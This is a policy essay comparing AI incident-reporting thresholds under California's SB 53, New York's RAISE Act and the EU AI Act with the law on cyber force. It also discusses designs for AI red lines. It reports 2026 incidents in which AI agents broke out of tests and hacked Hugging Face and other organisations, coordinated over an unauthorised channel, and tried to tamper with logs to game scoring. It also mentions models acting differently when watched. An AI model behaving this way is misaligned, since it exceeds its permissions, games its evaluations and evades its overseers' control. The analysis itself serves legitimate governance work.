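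SB 53 has a second set of definitions for protecting employees who report dangers. Under these, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting an event that her employer has no duty to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version. New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Their rules on reporting and penalties differ. Under New York's amending bill, the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report an incident within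 72 hours of concluding that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York's wording on timing is better than California's. California's fifteen days run from "discovering" an incident, which gives a developer some reason to investigate slowly. New York's period can begin before the developer has concluded that an incident occurred.

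### The EU's list of harms and its deadlines

Article 3(49) of the AI Act contains no figure. As reproduced in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, it defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
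- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death meets this law's threshold, and the AI system need not have behaved in any particular way. The law also has the broadest causal test of the three, since it covers deaths that a system leads to indirectly, through any number of steps.

In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that the reporting duty in Article 73 covers high-risk systems, while Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The guidance does not give details of the Article 55 duty. These are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply.

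Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

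Developers can take five days longer to report a death than an intrusion. This order makes sense if the purpose is to let officials intervene, because an intrusion may still be spreading when the report arrives, though it looks odd as a ranking of harms.

The five-day category raises a harder problem because a cybersecurity breach is not among the four results in Article 3(49), and the Code expressly gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A developer could argue that a break-in that harmed no person, property, infrastructure or right was never a serious incident, so the five-day period never began. The regulator could answer that the Code's drafters deliberately named cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights. They seem to have wanted conduct to trigger the five-day period, even though the Act defines a serious incident by its harm.

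| Term | Harm and figure | Conduct required | Causal link | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in one incident | Help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control | Developer materially contributes | Large developers publish a safety plan and follow it |
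| Critical safety incident (California, New York) | One death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or no harm if the model deceives its developer | Interference with weights, loss of control or deception, unless a catastrophic risk has materialised | "Causing" or "results in" | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, and 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Serious incident (EU) | One death, or serious harm of the listed kinds | None | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Report within 2 to 15 days under the Code |

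### Is lost business property?

Suppose all three laws apply to the developer in version B, whose AI agent caused the five-day blackout. The agent broke into the grid's computers unsupervised, which easily satisfies the conduct condition for a catastrophic risk. Whether the blackout caused enough harm is harder to determine.

The blackout's eight deaths are far below the casualty threshold, but serious injuries count equally, so 43 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. If no one was seriously injured, whether the blackout met the law's harm threshold would depend on the $1.4 billion that businesses lost.

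SB 53 covers damage to or loss of "property", which it defines only as "tangible or intangible property". The victims' lawyers would say that intangible property includes financial interests, and would point out that the legislators expressly excluded the lost value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price. That exclusion would hardly be necessary if "property" already left out purely financial losses. The legislators also asked courts to interpret the act liberally, in line with its purposes.

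The developer's lawyers would reply that the shop owned the food that spoiled in its freezer, and perhaps its records, but not the sales it hoped to make on Tuesday, so missing those sales was not a loss of property. On this view, the equity exclusion is just a precaution. They would add that legislators could have written "economic loss" if they had wanted to count every economic loss.

The developer has the slightly better argument, because "damage to, or loss of" most naturally describes something the victim already owned. The choice of reading could decide the case. If $300 million of the loss was spoiled goods and $1.1 billion was missed sales, the harm is less than a third of the threshold on the developer's reading and 40 per cent above it on the victims' reading. On the developer's reading, the threshold is not met if missed sales make up $400 million or more of the $1.4 billion total.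 American legislators set an exact dollar threshold but left open whether economic loss counts when nothing is broken, the same question that has divided governments over cyber force.

The developer would probably have to report version B anyway. An agent that exceeds its instructions and breaks into a power grid looks like a loss of control, and a loss of control that causes even one death is a critical safety incident. The hospital's failed generator matters again here, because "causing" requires a stricter link than "materially contribute". New York's bill expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm.

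The eight deaths could also fall under the clause about a catastrophic risk that materialises. The developer would argue that such a risk materialises only when more than 50 people are hurt or $1 billion of property is lost. A regulator could argue that the agent already posed a risk on that scale and that the deaths were harm resulting from it. The regulator's reading applies the figures to potential harm rather than actual harm, which fits the word "risk" but greatly weakens them as a threshold.

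In the EU, a single death is enough to make version B a serious incident, and a death resulting from the generator's failure counts because the agent "indirectly" led to it. The two-day reporting deadline probably does not apply, since engineers restored the power with the equipment intact, which made the disruption reversible. The developer would have five days to report because of the break-in.

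If the blackout were twenty separate outages, the result under American law would change. SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident", so each $70 million outage would probably be counted separately, even if one flaw caused them all. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, identified this gap in an earlier comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act. They found no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, no duty to report near misses and no means of escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. The Code lets developers save paperwork by reporting several similar incidents together, but it does not combine the harm.

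California's officials will review some of the act's definitions every year from 2027, including the one based on training compute, but not the harm thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Leaving those out is reasonable because fifty deaths will be as bad in 2040 as they are now, although inflation will slowly lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold. Needing less revision is one practical advantage of thresholds based on effects over those based on computing power.

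### What the agents did in 2026

The best-documented event began on 7 July, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Over the following week, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that the agents coordinated on the board over several days. About 700 of the agents took part, according to the news agency AFP.

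OpenAI gives a similar account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says its models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, and attributes the events mainly to an unreleased research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also entered other third parties' systems, and that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

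None of this describes an injury or broken equipment. The agents were trying to do well in the test. According to Greenblatt's summary, their efforts to make the scoring program accept cheats included attempts to tamper with logs. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

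The three independent investigators, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They produced a 91-page report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). There were good practical reasons for a limit, since they had little time. But under a rule that counts harm from "a single incident", whoever chooses the dates also influences the total harm counted.

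Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Unlike visiting a server, running hostile code on a computer changes what the computer does, but the harm to 15 systems is far below a billion dollars.

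The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an account the same summer. According to Schwab and colleagues, it recorded nineteen events in ten test runs, with agents taking unsanctioned action against "real systems and people". The number of events suggests that this was not a single freak accident, though a few runs may have produced most of them.

The access in June to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raises a different issue because the scheme holds personal information. If an agent only viewed a stranger's health record without permission, it would injure nobody and destroy no property, so the incident would not meet the American thresholds. It might meet a definition like the EU's, which includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy.

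### Classifying the incidents

The table applies the cyber force test as though a state had run the agents, because the test would not apply otherwise. The numerical threshold is the American figure for casualties and property. The conduct-based line forbids an AI agent from entering a computer system without authorisation.

| Event | Cyber force test | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Line against unauthorised access |
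|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Not force: intrusion without physical damage or a serious outage | Not met | Breach |
| Medicare portal, June | Access alone is not force | Access alone does not meet it | Breach if nobody had authorised the access |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations, disclosed July | Not force: intrusions of limited extent | Not met | Three breaches, or more if each system counts |
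| UK AI Security Institute, nineteen events | Not force unless an event caused serious harm | Not met unless an event caused harm on that scale | Breach for each event in which an agent entered a system without permission |
| Version B of the grid case | Arguable: eight deaths and a long outage, but no physical damage | Met only if lost business is property | Breach at entry |

The conduct is clearest in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. As expected, these cases breach the conduct-based line but do not meet either harm test. Small errors in the facts would not change this classification. The Hugging Face intrusion would have reached the American threshold only if cleaning up after it had cost more than $1 billion, not far below what the drug maker Merck claimed for its losses from NotPetya.

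The pattern supports only limited conclusions, because these events became known as intrusions that had done limited damage. A list of AI incidents chosen for their harm, such as deaths linked to medical software, might show the opposite pattern. The line against unauthorised access also misses some misconduct. It would not cover one of the British events, for example, if the agent involved deceived a person without entering any system.

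American law also has a test that does not depend on these figures. The one clause in SB 53 that requires no harm concerns deceiving the developer, and it may cover what OpenAI's agents did. They communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised and tried to tamper with logs. This happened during a test of hacking ability, not one designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents were deceiving a scoring program, not subverting the company's controls, and that the episode did not show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. The first argument is hard to sustain because the agents had got out onto the internet. The second is more arguable because nobody had measured the level of risk needed for comparison.

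OpenAI's technical report says that the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. If the clause did apply, a fifteen-day reporting period starting then would have ended on 4 August. The EU Code's five-day period for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July, assuming that the Code covers an unreleased research model. New York's 72-hour period would have ended on 23 July, had its law been in force. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, before all three deadlines, but a public statement is not the same as a report to a regulator. Some of these periods would have begun much sooner if the warning signs weeks earlier had already given OpenAI reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable incident.

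### A missed warning or a sensible threshold

People who think the harm tests failed can cite *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, which calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the lack of damage isn't reassuring, because it depended on the agents' aim, which happened to be beating a test. Equally capable agents with as little supervision could have done far more harm if they had pursued a different aim, or if they had been in a hospital's network instead of a software company's. A rule that applies only once 50 people are hurt does not distinguish a lucky escape from no incident at all.

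Schwab and colleagues similarly object that enforcement "waits on harm" because most of the national bans they collected restrict uses. The Code of Practice comes close to addressing this problem. It defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, which fits the Hugging Face attack well. But its reporting rules include near misses only as background data, to be attached once a serious incident has occurred.

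The reply is that an alarm and a finding of breach serve different purposes. Saying that a red line has been crossed is supposed to be the gravest accusation one party can make against another, and it will lose its force if governments make it every week. Schwab and colleagues cite a public database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day, up from 233 the year before. Many were presumably nothing like a cyberattack, but the number of agents with internet access is growing. On this view, the harm tests worked in July because they distinguished a frightening but limited intrusion from an attack that kills people. OpenAI still paused some of its training, published its findings and let outsiders in.

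This defence is convincing about the label but much less so about the alarm. OpenAI acted voluntarily, after its reputation had begun to suffer. Other countries would also have learned little from the reports required by law, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. A foreign government would therefore depend on the developer's willingness to disclose whether agents like these had attacked its hospitals.

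A conduct-based line is also difficult to apply to testing. The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's breaches and the nineteen British events all happened during tests. If a red line against unauthorised access had no exception for testing, a government institute would have put Britain in breach, perhaps several times, while looking for the behaviour the line is meant to prevent. Its officials would then have had good reason to test or publish less. A general exception for testing, however, would have excused all of these incidents.

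Drafters could exempt only what an agent does inside the tester's own computers. Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered would still count as victims of a breach, and developers would have a strong reason to seal their test environments properly. But any of the nineteen events that reached an outsider's system would also count as a breach, including those the institute had reported voluntarily.

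## Whether the reasoning carries over from cyber force to AI

The AI intrusions of 2026 did too little harm to count as force under the cyber test. Whether the test is still a good model for AI red lines depends on whether the reasons for judging cyber operations by their effects also hold for AI. Written out, the argument for copying the model is:

1. People can compare harms that different techniques cause.
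2. Outsiders can observe harm more easily than the technical features of a system.
3. Rivals that will not disclose their technology can still agree on which outcomes to forbid.
4. Governments should therefore define a breach of an AI red line by its effects.

### Comparing harms across techniques

Deaths and blackouts are easy to compare, regardless of what caused them. But an AI system that has escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone does not resemble any harm that states have already agreed to forbid.

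A defender of the cyber model could reply that lawyers should compare things by what they do, regardless of form. Thanapat Chatinakrob argued along these lines at an April 2026 workshop run by the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, according to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026). He said that data serving the same function as physical infrastructure deserves similar protection in war. The same reasoning could cover poisoned training data, which another speaker, Samuel White, discussed. Suppose someone secretly alters the data used to train a military system, and the system later picks the wrong targets. The tampering causes no immediate damage, but neither does a saboteur's tampering with shells in a factory.

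Comparing functions extends the premise to more cases, but a treaty would still have to forbid the escape by name.

### Observing harm from outside

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced an intrusion that it said was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face therefore saw the damage before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, which supports the premise that harm is easier to observe.

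An AI red line covers only harm that an AI system causes, but people can see a harm without knowing who or what caused it. In version B of the grid case, everyone in the region knows at once that the power is off. To show that an AI agent cut the power, and whose agent it was, investigators need logs that the developer holds. An effects-based rule was supposed to make this kind of technical evidence unnecessary.

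The best reply is that victims have their own records. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions, and few human intruders work at that volume. A treaty could also require developers to keep logs and hand them over after a serious incident. The premise therefore holds for measuring damage, but proving a breach still requires some access to the developer's systems.

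### Agreeing on outcomes without sharing technology

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is a counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union guarded their weapons secrets closely, yet in 1991 they signed a treaty that limited the weapons themselves, regardless of the harm they might do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI, with detailed technical requirements and sophisticated ways of checking compliance.

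Governments have also failed to agree on outcomes. Mei Ching Liu told the Singapore workshop that a UN expert group has argued for over a decade about whether to define autonomous weapons as "lethal". Some states want the word because it would confine any rules to deadly systems. Others object that lethality is an effect of how a weapon is used, so it does not belong in a definition.

Missiles were unusually easy to regulate, which supports the premise, because an inspector could count launchers without learning how to build a warhead. Examining an AI model closely enough to know what it can do may reveal things worth stealing, and anyone who copies the model's weights has the whole model. Even the arrangement for missiles did not last. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, and accused the United States of violating it.

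Outcomes are therefore a plausible subject for a first agreement between governments that distrust each other, but not the only one or an easy one. So far, governments and developers have mostly taken a different approach. In Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI risk thresholds, and 16 developers made related commitments. Jackson and colleagues find that the resulting thresholds are mostly qualitative or based on capabilities.

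Even if all three premises were true, they would support only the claim that governments can compare, observe and agree on effects. The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that a rule triggered by harm would take effect soon enough to be useful.

### What each threshold triggers

A state that suffers an armed attack may respond with force, so governments have good reason to keep the threshold for an armed attack high, to stop a crisis from becoming a war, and vague, to let them decide case by case. The lower threshold, for a use of force, can also limit a government's own plans. According to Just Security, an American memo on letting private companies attack foreign cybercrime groups rules out operations likely to reach either threshold, so setting the thresholds lower would leave the US government's contractors able to do less.

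Crossing an AI red line might lead only to a report, an inspection or a temporary halt. A government can justify these responses on much weaker evidence than it would need for a military strike. Suppose that a missed breach would cost $100 billion, and that acting on a correct alarm would prevent the whole loss and cost nothing. A needless two-week halt would cost $1 billion, and a needless strike $400 billion. The government should then act if the chance of a breach is greater than C ÷ (C + 100), where C is the cost of acting needlessly, in billions of dollars. That threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent, for the halt and 400 ÷ 500, or 80 per cent, for the strike.

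An AI line could therefore be lower and more exact than the line for armed attack. But developers would still have an incentive to keep it vague, because a halt is expensive for them, and their governments may take their side. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats red lines as among the most aggressive proposals for reducing risk because they are meant to trigger large responses. The researchers interviewed were divided. One former employee of a leading laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some thought enforcing red lines would require unjustifiable surveillance.

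Drafters could reduce this resistance by attaching different consequences to different levels of harm. For example, one death might require a report, and five might require a halt. The law on force cannot easily do this because its thresholds come from a few words in the Charter that states do not want to renegotiate.

### Accidents that begin at home

The law on force assumes that one state has acted against another. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, there was no obvious foreign government to complain. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would not take legal action. If an AI treaty relied on victims to bring cases, this break-in might not have led to one.

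American domestic law has a gap here too. In the same report, law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently". *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, also says that it is unclear who is responsible for an agent's acts, but that the victim's own duties, such as notifying people of a data breach, are unchanged.

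Accidents are easier to investigate than state operations in one respect, because a cyber unit hides its work, whereas a developer whose agent has misbehaved may find the evidence and publish it, as OpenAI did. The developer's home government can also order it to produce records. But a developer will be less willing to report an accident that puts its country in breach of a treaty. An agreement could treat prompt disclosure as a reason for a lighter response, and let any party request an investigation even if the victim would rather not pursue the matter.

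### Harm that nobody can undo

Fines and criminal penalties cannot deter AI behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website. Some participants in The Future Society's London discussion similarly worried that there might be very little time to intervene once a system could deceive its operators or secure its own survival.

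A cyberattack can also do permanent harm, such as when a patient dies in a blackout it causes. But the rule is still useful afterwards, because the victim can respond and the attacker has a reason not to try again. If an AI system has escaped everyone's control, no one could carry out an order to stop it, and punishing the developer would not restore control.

This is a strong argument against waiting for that harm, although nobody knows how likely the harm is. The argument is much weaker for AI harms in general. A bank can repay customers whom an AI system has defrauded, and OpenAI's agents did stop in July. The case for acting before any harm occurs therefore applies only to the few dangers whose first occurrence might leave no chance to recover.

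### A manual for war, none for peace

Most published work is about states using AI in war, where these differences matter least. The nearest equivalent to the *Tallinn Manual* is being written at West Point, the American military academy. Drafting began in January 2025 and should continue into 2027, according to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Schmitt leads the project with Sean Watts. Its workshops have covered AI-enabled cyber operations and chemical, biological and nuclear materials, both of which appear in proposals for AI red lines.

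Watts told the Singapore workshop that the Tallinn projects had inspired the new manual. He said it would record a range of reasonable legal views without promoting one, that a "red team" would challenge the drafts, and that the editors would consult governments. NUS CIL gives 2028 as the year of publication. If the manual also judged AI operations by their effects, that would be only weak evidence for Schmitt's earlier method, because he leads this project too.

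Several speakers in Singapore doubted that explaining existing law is enough. Zhixiong Huang called for a new treaty because he thinks existing law leaves gaps in accountability, though he accepted that divisions among the major military powers make one difficult. Simon Chesterman observed that states have little interest in a strong global regulator. Jonathan Kwik, one of the manual's drafters, argued that lawyers must examine how developers design and train a system as well as what it does in an attack. His point counts against relying on effects alone, because many decisions that determine whether a system is lawful come long before it harms anyone.

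A manual on AI red lines in peacetime would face a more basic problem, because its experts would have no rule to restate comparable to the law on military AI. *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, an essay on citing the Tallinn rules, quotes Schmitt's description of his manual as "a restatement of the law. It does not make law." Most states accept that the UN Charter and the laws of war already apply to military AI, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, and Buchan reads the ban on force as covering AI-enabled weapons if their effects are serious enough. The Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals* reasonably argues that the agreed view of many experts deserves more weight than one scholar's opinion, but experts cannot create a missing rule by agreeing on it.

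No one seems to have published a proposal for a peacetime manual of this kind. *BLADERUNNER* (2022), a paper on detecting AI-generated faces, mentions a recommendation that the third *Tallinn Manual* include a rule on AI algorithms. More recently, Jon Truby has called for a legal and diplomatic plan in case a superintelligent AI escapes human control, according to NUS CIL's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. That plan would deal with an emergency and would not define a breach.

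*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) draws on cyber diplomacy more broadly. It treats two decades of cyber policy as a blueprint and recommends adapting existing cybersecurity rules before writing new ones. It also lists the failings of cyber policy, including slow progress and weak enforcement. The paper covers only the hostile use of AI and sets malfunctions aside. That choice was easier to defend in February 2025, before AI agents broke into real companies without anyone telling them to.

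Vignard, in *Promoting Responsible State Behavior*, asks whether the UN's cyber talks moved too slowly and excluded technologists and companies. The record gives this worry some support. States negotiated for about a decade before agreeing on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, and RUSI's *UN Norms* calls those norms the "high-water mark" of talks whose latest round ended in 2025.

None of these writers makes the whole argument for copying the cyber threshold. The premises at the start of this section are a reconstruction, and so are most of the objections to them.

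### An agreement based on effects alone

An AI agreement could use effects in at least three ways. Suppose the limit in each is five deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Under the simplest design, a breach occurs only when an AI system causes that much harm. Victims should not decide whether a breach has occurred, since governments have seldom accused anyone of using cyber force, even after serious attacks. A standing panel of investigators could do so instead, somewhat like air-accident investigators. It would need death records, audited losses, and logs from both the victim and the developer.

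The rule would not go out of date as models change, and it would not restrict harmless research. Its main weakness is that it would apply too late to prevent an engineered pandemic. It could also fail in slower cases because the panel cannot prove what caused the harm. Several of the experts in London feared that demands for "quantifiable evidence" would leave some psychological harms unaddressed.

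### Effects with capability tests as warnings

Drafters could keep the same definition of a breach and add tests that give an early warning. If a test showed that a model could design pathogens, nobody would be in breach, but the model's developer would have to report the result, accept an inspection or add safeguards.

Gupta and Reddie come closest to this design, although they treat a dangerous ability as part of the definition, not just a warning. They want testers to measure a model's ability to carry out tasks instead of its factual knowledge. A model may answer questions about the ingredients of a nerve agent without being able to plan a workable way to make it. Each test would state its data, its measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. If testers found that cheaper chips were enough for a dangerous task, the American government would update its export limits.

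Gupta and Reddie propose that an American standards agency do the testing, but China is unlikely to send its models there. An international body would need secure facilities that both sides trusted and enough authority to act on the results. National bodies are a poor model for that authority. Schwab and colleagues studied evaluation bodies in twenty jurisdictions and found that almost none had the power to act on their findings.

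The exact test levels could stay outside the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls its numerical limits guesses and suggests such details might belong elsewhere. It cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments may accept this more readily for levels that mark a warning than for levels that mark a breach, because less depends on a number they have not yet seen.

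Warnings that a model is dangerous will often be false. Suppose testers examine 100 models, two of which are dangerous, using a test that detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 5 per cent of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so only about 27 per cent of warnings will be correct. A warning is therefore ample reason to carry out an inspection, but far too little evidence to accuse a government of breaking a treaty.

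Tests can also miss dangers. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers may build models to do well on a benchmark, and the experts in London noted that some models already behave differently when they detect that they are being watched. Even when a test does give a warning, everyone may ignore it. The experts proposed "stop-gaps", restrictions that would take effect automatically at a set level of capability, but did not specify the level.

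### Effects with a short list of forbidden acts

The remaining design keeps the harm limit and adds a few acts that are breaches even if they hurt nobody. Global Partners Digital (2026) distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough. This distinction gives a reason to list some acts, but it fits mass surveillance better than an accidental escape. The better reason to list escape is that it may be impossible to respond afterwards.

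Some acts are easier to list than others. The post on the OECD's website describes unauthorised self-replication as a good candidate because it involves identifiable actions, whereas "power-seeking" might include an agent asking for more computing power to finish an ordinary task. Self-improvement is also hard to define. One of the AI researchers interviewed pointed out that even routine optimisation of a computer program could qualify.

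A regulator or the same international panel could judge these breaches, using network records and any copies of the model found on outside servers. Neither would have to estimate losses or trace a death back through a failed generator. A clear list might also help developers train their models. Sze Hong Lam, who spoke in Singapore about AI systems that follow treaties, thought such systems might work where the rules are clear and stable, but doubted they would work for the ambiguous law of armed conflict.

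The list could be so long that trivial acts would count as grave breaches, or it could omit a danger that nobody foresaw. Governments would also want exceptions. The experts in London expected states and developers to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. The post on the OECD's website would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, but says that for many current language models "probably they cannot". Taken literally, that requirement would stop much of the industry, so governments are more likely to agree to punish a listed act after it occurs.

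The table applies the three designs to four invented events. It assumes that the list forbids unauthorised self-copying and unauthorised entry into critical infrastructure.

| Event | Effects alone | Effects with warnings | Effects with listed acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B of the grid case | Breach once the harm reaches the limit | The same, but a test of hacking ability might have led to safeguards earlier | Breach when the agent enters the grid's computers |
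| An agent copies itself to outside servers and harms nobody | No breach | No breach, but a warning if testers had checked for this ability | Breach at the first copy |
| A laboratory model can design a pathogen, and nobody has used it | No breach | Warning | No breach, because the list covers acts and not abilities |
| Poisoned training data leads a hospital's AI system to kill six patients two years later | Breach at the fifth death, if investigators find the cause | The same, with a warning only if testers find the fault | The same as for effects alone, because poisoning data is not on the list |

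No design does best in every row. A list of acts catches the escaped agent earliest but misses the pathogen model, which only the tests detect. Drafters could combine tests with a list, but the negotiation would take longer. Only the harm limit is sure to apply to the poisoned hospital system, and not until five patients have died.
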